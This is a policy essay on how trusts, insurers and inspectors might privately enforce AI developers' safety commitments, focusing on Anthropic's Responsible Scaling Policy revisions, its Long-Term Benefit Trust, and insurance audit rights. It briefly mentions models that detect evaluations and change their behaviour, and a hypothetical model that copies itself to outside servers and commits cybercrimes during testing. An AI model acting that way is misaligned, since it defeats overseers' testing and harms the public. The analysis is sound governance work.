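# Private Enforcement of AI Developers' Safety Commitments: Trusts, Insurers, Oversight Boards and Inspectors

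## What a contractual enforcer is

Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, make public promises about safety. A developer may promise, for example, to hold back any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until it has strong protections against misuse. Developers call these promises commitments and collect them in documents called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to the frameworks, but no public authority enforces everything in them.

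A contractual enforcer is a private body that might help enforce an AI developer's safety commitments. Its power over the company comes from a contract, trust deed or charter that the company accepted. It could be a trust that elects directors, an insurer that inspects its client, a board that rules on disputed decisions, or a team of inspectors who can stop a release. The case for having one starts from the fact that a company can rewrite its own commitments.

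### A promise its author can rewrite

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In bold type, Anthropic (2023) committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the pause as perhaps the most notable part. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

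Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. But it gave up promises about future ones. For instance, security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model became a recommendation to the whole industry. Two promises to delay remain in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, and lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has that lead. The other applies if all relevant competitors can already show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

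Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. There was little support in Washington for regulation. Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to put in place. RAND, a research institute, had called the top tier of security for model files "currently not possible".

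Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required a pause, possibly of years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove that pressure. He also thinks people who want rigid promises underestimate how often such promises turn out to be mistakes.

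Critics mostly attacked the breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, which made future trust and coordination harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he believed a company that breaks a promise should face consequences. Karnofsky concedes that the policy gave the impression of being binding and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

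The text had always included an exception, which in the 2023 version covered an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. Williams and Freund describe how the second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. They say the loss of the pledge concerned them less partly because of this exception and partly because they already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. Their first reaction to the revision was rather negative, but they came to view it more favourably. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

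Both sides make reasonable arguments about the revision, and Karnofsky's argument about distorted measurement is a real problem for anyone who wants stronger sanctions. But neither side disputes how the revision was adopted, and no outside body had a veto over it. The chief executive and a designated officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors.

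Anthropic made smaller changes in the same way. Its online version history lists eight versions up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It judged the risk from this and a few other lapses to be minimal, and extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third-level safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but in each case the company bound by the rule also determined the facts and amended the text.

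The White House accord of September 2026 leaves that arrangement largely in place. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces most of the wording, each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems found. The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

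An outside auditor is more than some developers had accepted before. But the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The published terms also name no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report. "They understand that they have to self-police," Trump told reporters (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). Basu (2026) used similar words to sum up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

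### Where a private body gets its power

A contract is the simplest source of an enforcer's power. An insurer can refuse cover unless the developer grants it an audit right, the right to inspect the company's records, systems or staff. A firm of inspectors can ask for stop authority, the power to halt a defined action such as a training run or a release. A contract generally binds only those who sign it, and they can normally agree to change or end it.

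Under a trust deed, trustees hold property, such as shares in a developer, and must use it as the deed directs. The named beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take careless trustees to court, but a purpose trust has no named beneficiaries. Its trustees serve an aim, such as the safe development of AI. Unless the deed or a statute gives someone the job of enforcing that aim, nobody has an obvious right to complain when the trustees do nothing.

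Power can also come from rights attached to shares. A company's charter, its founding document, can create a special class of shares whose holder elects some of the directors or can block certain decisions. The holder acts from inside the company and can vote without a judge's permission. But shareholders can usually amend the charter with a large enough majority, so these rights are vulnerable. These sources of power are easy to combine. For example, a trust can hold special shares, and a contract can oblige a company not to amend its charter.

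Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This legal structure protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does much less to compel reluctant directors to do so, because the general public cannot sue over how directors balance the two.

Standing is the right to bring a claim. If a developer breaks a safety commitment and a stranger is harmed, the stranger may be able to sue for the injury under the general law of accidents, but cannot sue over the broken promise without standing. An enforcer that signed a contract has standing to sue on it, which is a large part of its usefulness.

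The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum that puts the claimant where it would have been had the other side performed. For a contractual enforcer this may be close to nothing, since a firm of inspectors loses little money when its client releases an untested model. The parties can fix a sum in advance, though courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. A court can also order the company to do what it promised, or forbid it to break the promise. Judges have discretion over such orders and tend to reserve them for cases where money would not be an adequate substitute. An order against a release must come before the release happens. The parties can also agree to arbitration, which is a route to a remedy rather than a remedy itself. A private tribunal hears the dispute, and courts enforce its award. Arbitration is attractive because the parties can choose expert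 arbitrators and set a timetable of days.

### What any enforcer needs

One promise will serve as a test case for every kind of enforcer: *a developer will not release a model that crosses a stated danger threshold until it has tested named safeguards.* Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, when it committed not to deploy models at its third safety level until thorough red-teaming (deliberate attacks by expert testers) found no risk of catastrophe.

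A public agency could enforce that promise, with powers over AI models like those the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has over medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of what makes such a body effective. Others can observe the conduct of whoever it governs, and it can demand a justification and impose consequences. An enforcer therefore needs access to facts, authority to judge and a sanction the developer wants to avoid. A private enforcer must also secure a standard to apply and protection against removal, both of which an agency normally gets from statute.

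**A standard to apply.** The agency would put the threshold and the safeguards into a regulation, which the developer could lobby against but could not edit. It would also have to settle questions the promise leaves open, such as whether a developer keeps its word if it runs the tests, fails them and releases the model anyway. Anthropic saw this gap in 2023 and distinguished promising a good result when a model is attacked in testing from promising only to carry out the attack. Most frameworks are looser. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as a pause. The scores depend on the researchers'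 judgement and cover only what the documents say, which may differ from what developers do. Still, a private enforcer that adopts a developer's framework as its rulebook will often be unable to tell whether the developer has broken it.

**Access to facts.** The agency could legally require a developer to hand over its test results before any release, and punish it for falsifying them. The FDA, for example, reviews medical devices before they reach the market and keeps a database of harm reported afterwards. A contractual enforcer sees only what its audit right covers and has to bargain for anything else. Both may still see too little, because recent models can, as Rost notes, detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's files and training records does not solve this problem.

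**Authority to judge.** The agency would decide whether the tests met the rule. The developer could argue its case and appeal, but could not make the decision itself. Under the 2026 policy, by contrast, Anthropic leaves the final decision on most risk assessments to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer. Where the policy calls for outside reviewers, they may publish their disagreement but cannot overrule anyone. A private body's ruling binds a company only if the company agreed in advance to be bound.

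**A strong sanction.** The agency could refuse permission to release the model, and could withdraw it later. The FDA has both powers over medical devices and can also issue recalls, which is one reason Rost rates its accountability as strong. Existing AI law is milder. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A rich company might treat the fine as a cost of doing business, and it might also delete the promise before breaking it. A contractual enforcer has no legal power to fine anyone, but it can cancel insurance, vote out directors, withhold a certificate that customers want, or sue for whatever the contract allows.

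**Protection against removal.** A developer cannot dismiss a public agency, although legislators can repeal its mandate or cut its funding, and a new president can appoint a head who prefers to leave the industry alone. A private enforcer is less protected from the developer, because the developer or its investors may hold an override, a power of shareholders to amend or end the enforcer's role without its consent.

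The agency's rules also bind every developer that does business in its territory, including those that object, whereas a contract, however well drafted, binds only the developers that sign it. A contract that held Anthropic to its 2023 pledge would have left its rivals free to carry on, which is the situation the company gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that third parties with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations, and that in the shorter run independent bodies might enforce high standards "via voluntary mechanisms".

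## The case for a trust that elects the board

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive or tell managers to hold back a product. Shareholders normally elect those directors. A body with the right to choose most of them could influence safety decisions from inside a developer without first catching it breaking a rule. Anthropic created such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. OpenAI's foundation has a comparable role, although OpenAI also has an agreement with state attorneys general (Fortune, 2026).

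### The argument about incentives

Anthropic argues that directors of an ordinary company have an incentive to put shareholders' financial interests first. Shareholders elect them, can vote them out and can sue them for breach of duty, and the company often pays them partly in shares.

That may do little harm when everyone a company affects can bargain with it. Customers can refuse a high price, and workers can refuse a dangerous job. But people who live near a polluting factory have no contract with its owner and cannot charge for the smoke. Economists call such costs externalities. Anthropic thinks AI may create them on an unprecedented scale, including "fundamental threats to humanity", and it expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as these externalities grow. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, add that AI companies do not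 yet face the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped draft the arrangement, so they are its best-informed commentators but also its advocates.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally delay a lucrative model on safety grounds. But stockholders normally elect the board of such a company, and they could vote out a director who did this. The trust's designers therefore wanted people with no financial stake in Anthropic to choose most of its board. Anthropic describes the trust as a different kind of stockholder.

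Anthropic expected the trustees to influence rare, major decisions but not to interfere in daily business, where it thinks safety and commercial success usually go together. For example, trustees could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against foreign states, even if a rival reached the market first.

A trust also avoids the pressure on measurement that Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old pledge, because trustees do not need a threshold to act. They can replace a director who slants the evidence or support one who departs from a rule that no longer makes sense. But this flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to show that trustees have failed, since trustees who do nothing may not have broken any rule.

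Trustees without shares have no financial reason to favour profit or to be vigilant. A trustee who only skims the papers before a meeting loses no money if the model turns out to be dangerous. The case for a trust therefore depends heavily on who the trustees are, what they can find out and who can replace them.

### How Anthropic built it

The trust's power comes from a class of shares, Class T, which Anthropic added to its charter at the end of its third major funding round. The trustees use these shares to elect and remove some directors. At first they could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. Investors in the third and later rounds received one seat. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so that it could correct mistakes, and because it thought young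 companies work best with few people to consult.

Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter, cites as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice does not give the trustees a veto, so if they object, they have to act through the directors.

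According to Morley and colleagues, a separate agreement lets trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. As written, the right is broad. Because it covers resources, trustees who cannot interpret a technical test report could presumably ask for expert help.

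Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have elected their successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the final choice. Trustees serve one year at a time, which Morley and colleagues present as a way for them to re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also mean that a trustee who falls out with the other four can lose their seat within months.

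The company can enforce the deed, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees are therefore legally answerable to the parties they are meant to check. Because the trust's purpose includes balancing stockholders' financial interests with everyone else's interests, a group of investors could plausibly sue trustees for neglecting the investors, but members of the public have no equivalent right to sue trustees who neglect safety.

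Trustees and stockholders can also agree to amend the deed and charter. Trustees and directors could do so too until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees' consent, an override that Anthropic calls a failsafe and Fortune calls a kill switch. Anthropic defends it by arguing that people rarely get an experiment like this right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because by then the company should have more experience and the stakes should be higher.

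Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave percentages when they described the override. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, which compares claims about Anthropic with its charter, gives some, but a language model did the checking, so the figures deserve some caution. According to this entry, there were two routes to an override in the early years, one of which needed 75% of stockholders' votes. That general threshold later rose to 85%. A companion entry, Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), confirms the 85% and describes an alternative to it that required agreement from holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The entries conflict on whether the higher threshold began in November 2024 or a year later.

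### What changed at the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the offer price as $83. To prepare for the sale, the company reorganised its stock into five classes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors in October, sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
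|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

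The trust's stock is now a single share with no expiry date. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' new Class F share would give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time. New stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, because the number of votes attached to the Class F share adjusts whenever the company issues stock.

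Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore does not control the 50.1% alone. The arrangement starts to wind down once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company takes the share back without payment 450 days later.

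The trust would keep its power to appoint directors after the founders lost theirs. At that point, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust could eventually have more say than anyone else in choosing the board, a position it now shares with the founders.

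The board has seven seats. According to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried shortly before the listing, the trust elects three directors outright and the other shareholders elect three. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can decide who fills the shareholders' three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and Anthropic expects the founders to control that committee.

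Anthropic can still truthfully tell investors that the trust "generally" has authority over a majority of the board, because all four directors the trust nominates sit in Class T seats. But in a dispute with the founders, the trust can be sure of choosing only three directors. The founders cannot impose their own candidate for the seventh seat, but their committee can reject the trust's candidate or stop the trustees from removing a director. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

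The trust's power over the board helps a founder sit on the committee that can block the trust. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over most of the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee.

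There is a respectable case for giving the founders this much power, but it differs from the case for the trust, which rested on people with no money in the company. The founders can resist investors who want to sacrifice safety for quick returns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which drew on an early copy of the filing, reported that Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. Each holding is worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the founders have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with around $4 billion.

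### Whether outside investors can still override the trust

The founders' votes probably count towards an override of the trust, which would make it almost impossible for outside investors to remove the trust alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. His reading fits the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on only a few matters, and a change to the trust could well be one of them.

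The weight of the founders' votes is less certain. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, but Libnanews reports that changes to the Class T share have their own conditions. The 85% threshold may also be out of date. An analysis by loops of the charter, as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. A clause on converting the Class T share required the trust's consent. The analysis concludes that any override must be in the trust agreement.

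If the 85% threshold still applies, the result depends on which votes count. The founders keep about 22% of the Class A shares after the sale, according to a Russian report, Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. Class A carries 49.9% of general votes, so those shares give the founders about 11% of the total. Adding the 50.1% from Class F brings them to roughly 61.1%.

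| Votes that count | Founders | Everyone else | Could everyone else reach 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | 61.1% | 38.9% | No |
| Class A only | 22% | 78% | No |
| Class A and Class N, one vote per share | About 10% | About 90% | Yes, if nearly all agreed |

Even if only Class A shares count and the Class F share does not, outside holders fall seven percentage points short. Each founder has about 3.2%, so with all their own shares voted in favour, outside holders would still need at least three founders to join them.

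The last row assumes that Class N shares would have an ordinary vote, which is unlikely. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million Class N shares in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total near 17 billion shares. The founders' combined 1.7 billion shares are therefore about a tenth of the company. If both the founders' shares and the fund's are subtracted, practically every remaining outside holder would have to vote for the override.

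The founders could not reach 85% alone either. Even with the Class F share, they would need another 24 percentage points, about three-fifths of the votes that others hold. But they would start much closer to 85% than anyone else. If Mowshowitz is right that the employees' support is enough, the current rule may be easier for the founders to satisfy than the 85% figure suggests.

### What the trustees have done

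Most of the trust's visible record consists of appointments. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND. By late October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who had joined that month. One seat was empty. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was no longer listed as a trustee.

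The four trustees are distinguished and have reputations that do not depend on Anthropic, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That criticism has some force, since trustees who cannot judge a technical dispute may have to rely on the company's explanation of it. But their main job is to choose directors, which requires judgement about people at least as much as knowledge of machine learning.

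The directors come mostly from business. loops attributes the appointment of three serving directors to the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, so that attribution is an inference. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Narasimhan, having run a drug company, is at least familiar with holding back a product until its tests are finished.

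When Narasimhan was appointed on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors elected by the trust now formed a majority of the board, well inside the four-year limit. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. Jay Kreps, another director the trust had elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. For about five months, Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on safety, because the chief executive is entitled to break a tie. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

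The vacancy is the most troubling part of the record because the trustees had an important power and left it partly unused. This did not depend on an override or on hostile investors. The trustees may have had good reasons, since few people have the right experience and no conflict of interest, and Anthropic was about to reorganise its board for the listing. But an enforcer that takes five months to fill a decisive seat provides much less protection in the meantime.

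The trustees are only consulted on amendments to Anthropic's safety policy, and when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, directors elected by the trust were not yet a majority of the board. According to a thesythesis.ai blog post in *The Filing*, the trust can also request an external review of the company's risk reports. If so, trustees could get a second opinion before challenging the board.

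Anthropic says that part of the trust's job is to advise the board and leadership. Advice may matter a great deal if the chief executive respects the person who gives it, and trustees are harder to ignore than ordinary consultants because they can replace directors. But outsiders can rarely tell whether the advice changed a decision or supported one that managers had already made.

Two of the most important documents, the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, were still not public on 7 October, on the eve of the listing, loops reports. The trust agreement should show who can override the trustees and who can take them to court. The voting agreement may require the trust to choose directors in a particular way. The analysis suggested that Anthropic might release both with its listing papers, but argued that the public should not have had to wait.

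### Applying the trust to the example promise

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a model that has crossed a stated danger threshold, although nobody has tested the named safeguards. The trustees would first have to find out. The known examples of actions that require advance notice are transfers of a capable model or of most of the company's shares, which don't include an ordinary release to customers. The trustees could still request the company's safety test results under their information agreement. Such results seem well within the trust's purpose, and a missing report would itself be a warning.

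Once the trustees know, they can tell the board and the chief executive that the release would break the promise, but they cannot order either to wait. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei. They can only elect or remove directors, who would then have to decide what to do about him and the release.

If four of the seven directors already agree with the trustees, the board can halt the release that day. If the trust's own directors disagree, the trustees can replace three of them. The three new directors would still need a fourth vote, which might come from the seventh director. If that director also favours the release, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to appoint someone else, and the founders could refuse it.

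The trust has more influence when trustees act early. Before appointing a director, they can ask whether the candidate would vote to delay an untested model, and they can follow the company's testing plans for months before a launch. Directors who know the trustees are watching may insist on the tests without any confrontation. But trustees who learn in the last week that the company plans to release a model untested cannot block the release themselves, and the managers can go ahead unless a majority of the board stops them.

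## The case for insurers with audit rights

Unlike trustees without shares, an insurer that covers a developer's accidents might lose a lot of money if it overlooks a dangerous model. A liability policy pays people whom the client has harmed, usually up to a fixed limit, and the insurer keeps the premiums it does not pay out. This gives it a financial reason to want fewer accidents, and before it agrees to cover anything, it can ask for the right to audit the developer.

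### Why an insurer would try to prevent accidents

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that insurers can overcome moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Economists have often expected insurance to have this effect. Ben-Shahar and Logue also argued that in some fields insurers could collect and use safety information better than government.

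The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, explains the insurer's motives. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs the client, and take business from its rivals. Once the client has paid the premium, the insurer also gains from every covered loss the client avoids. Clients often don't know what a precaution is worth until an insurer offers a discount for it.

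The legal scholar Anat Lior applied the idea to AI in *Insuring AI* (2021). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites her for the argument that insurance can also help innovation and competition, because small companies find it harder than large ones to spread their risks.

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard only if something has already made the client too careless, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, although AIUC did not fund the research.

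He gives several reasons why frontier developers, those with the most advanced models, may take too little care. They are racing for a market each believes could be enormous. A company pays for its own safety research, but competitors also benefit, and a disaster at one developer could ruin the reputation of all of them. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect rare events. An insurer is not racing to release a model, so it may judge the danger more soberly.

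Trout expects insurers to add little for everyday product faults, because customers already punish developers whose chatbots invent facts. He thinks insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product. Most developers' safety commitments address these same events.

Some scholars emphasise instead that a company without enough money to compensate its victims has less reason to protect them. Trout doubts that this is the main problem for AI. He judged in 2025 that the largest technology companies could pay a sudden $20 billion claim, while several start-ups probably could not. Anthropic has since become far richer. Its offer price and approximate share count imply a value of about $1.4 trillion. But a developer that can pay for most accidents itself needs insurance less, and so has less reason to accept an insurer's demands.

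### What an insurer can do

Insurers exert influence mostly through underwriting, in which they decide whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Underwriting begins with an application form. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias testing and model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and limits. The company's answers can become warranties, which are promises in the policy. If the company breaks one, the insurer may be able to reject a claim.

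Checking every answer on an insurance application would be expensive, so an insurer can accept most answers at first, investigate the few clients who later make a claim, and cancel the policy of anyone who lied about something important. Ben-Shahar and Logue think this encourages honest applications at low cost. It suits frequent, moderate losses but not catastrophes, because the insurer would discover a false safety report only after the harm was done.

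Insurers can inspect a client before any loss occurs. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how a client has built a landfill. An AI insurer can hire people to attack a model and see whether its safeguards hold. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that this is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how frequently a system makes errors. However, courts can hold an insurer liable when it takes on serious safety work for a client, so a cautious insurer may prefer to inspect less.

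The insurer then sets a price, which can include a discount for taking a precaution. The client can compare the discount with what the precaution costs, whereas a regulator usually has to decide whether everyone must adopt it. But the insurer must be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and how widely customers use its models, would make rapid expansion more expensive. This might slow the industry, but it would not reward developers for testing their models properly.

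When an insurer cannot calculate the right discount for a precaution, it can make the precaution a condition of cover. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor login. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover any developer that does not test its safeguards before release.

Exclusions remove particular losses from a policy. A narrow exclusion can encourage care. For example, if a policy excludes harm from untested models, the developer bears that loss but can regain cover by testing them. A blanket exclusion for AI has no such effect, because developers lose the same cover however careful they are.

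A questionnaire from January may describe a model that the developer has replaced by June. The insurer therefore needs to monitor its client during the policy year, for instance by requiring incident reports and repeating its tests after major updates. Cyber insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires and now scan clients' systems continuously.

When a policy expires, the insurer can refuse to renew it. This threat is weak if a less demanding competitor will insure the developer, but stronger if every insurer refuses, because according to Trout, developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell AI to large businesses. A developer without coverage could lose more in sales to those businesses than it could have claimed from the insurer.

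All these tools can reduce harm, but the insurer's aim is to reduce its own payouts. Trout concedes that spending on lawyers sometimes does this better than spending on safety engineers. After some cyber incidents, insurers have provided lawyers who kept outside investigators' findings from the client to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the client less likely to lose in court, but it also made the fault harder for the client to fix.

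### An audit clause that reaches unreleased models

An ordinary audit right might cover only the products a developer listed when it bought the policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such a policy gives the insurer little reason to look at a model still in training. But a model can do damage before release. Trout gives the example of one that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

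To reach such a model, the clause would have to cover systems that the developer is training, testing or using internally. It would also have to require the developer to notify the insurer of certain events, for example the start of a training run above a stated size, because an insurer cannot ask to inspect a model it has never heard of. The developer should also have to give notice when a test result is close to a danger threshold. The insurer would then need a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to inspect the model before release.

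In addition to the model card, the insurer's engineers would need the raw test results, including those from failed and abandoned tests, and permission to question the staff who ran them. They would also have to run their own tests on the model, with its safeguards on and off. The developer would reasonably worry about leaks, so the engineers might have to work on its premises and use its equipment. However, a confidentiality term could go too far by stopping the insurer from warning a public authority about an immediate danger.

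The clause must also say what happens if the developer refuses access or releases the model early, because otherwise the developer could ignore the inspectors' report. The insurer might suspend cover for that model or the whole policy.

### A safeguard the insurer would not demand

An example with invented figures shows why an insurer might not press for a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance and reduce the expected loss by $50 million a year, so it is well worth buying.

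Now suppose the developer's cover stops at $500 million. The insurer's expected payout is only $5 million a year, and the safeguard would save it $2.5 million. If it required the safeguard, it could afford to cut the premium by about $2.5 million, but the developer would have to spend $20 million. The developer would do better to find a less demanding insurer or go without cover, so the insurer has no reason to require the safeguard.

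| Limit of cover | Insurer's expected payout without the safeguard | Insurer's saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

The insurer's saving matches the cost of the safeguard only when the limit reaches $4 billion.

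With a $500 million limit, the remaining $47.5 million of the benefit goes to whoever would bear the loss above the limit. If that is the developer, and it believes the figures, it should buy the safeguard without prompting. The insurer's indifference matters when the developer thinks it could escape liability, could not pay for the loss, or does not believe the danger is real.

Actual premiums might narrow the gap. Insurers charge extra for risks they cannot measure, and Trout's conversations with them suggested a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. For $500 million of cover, that would be $30–50 million, far more than the expected payout in the example. Halving this premium in return for the safeguard would save the developer $15–25 million a year, which could close the gap. But the premium is high because the insurer is unsure how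 large the risk is, and it may therefore not believe that the safeguard halves that risk.

### Higher liability, compulsory cover and pools

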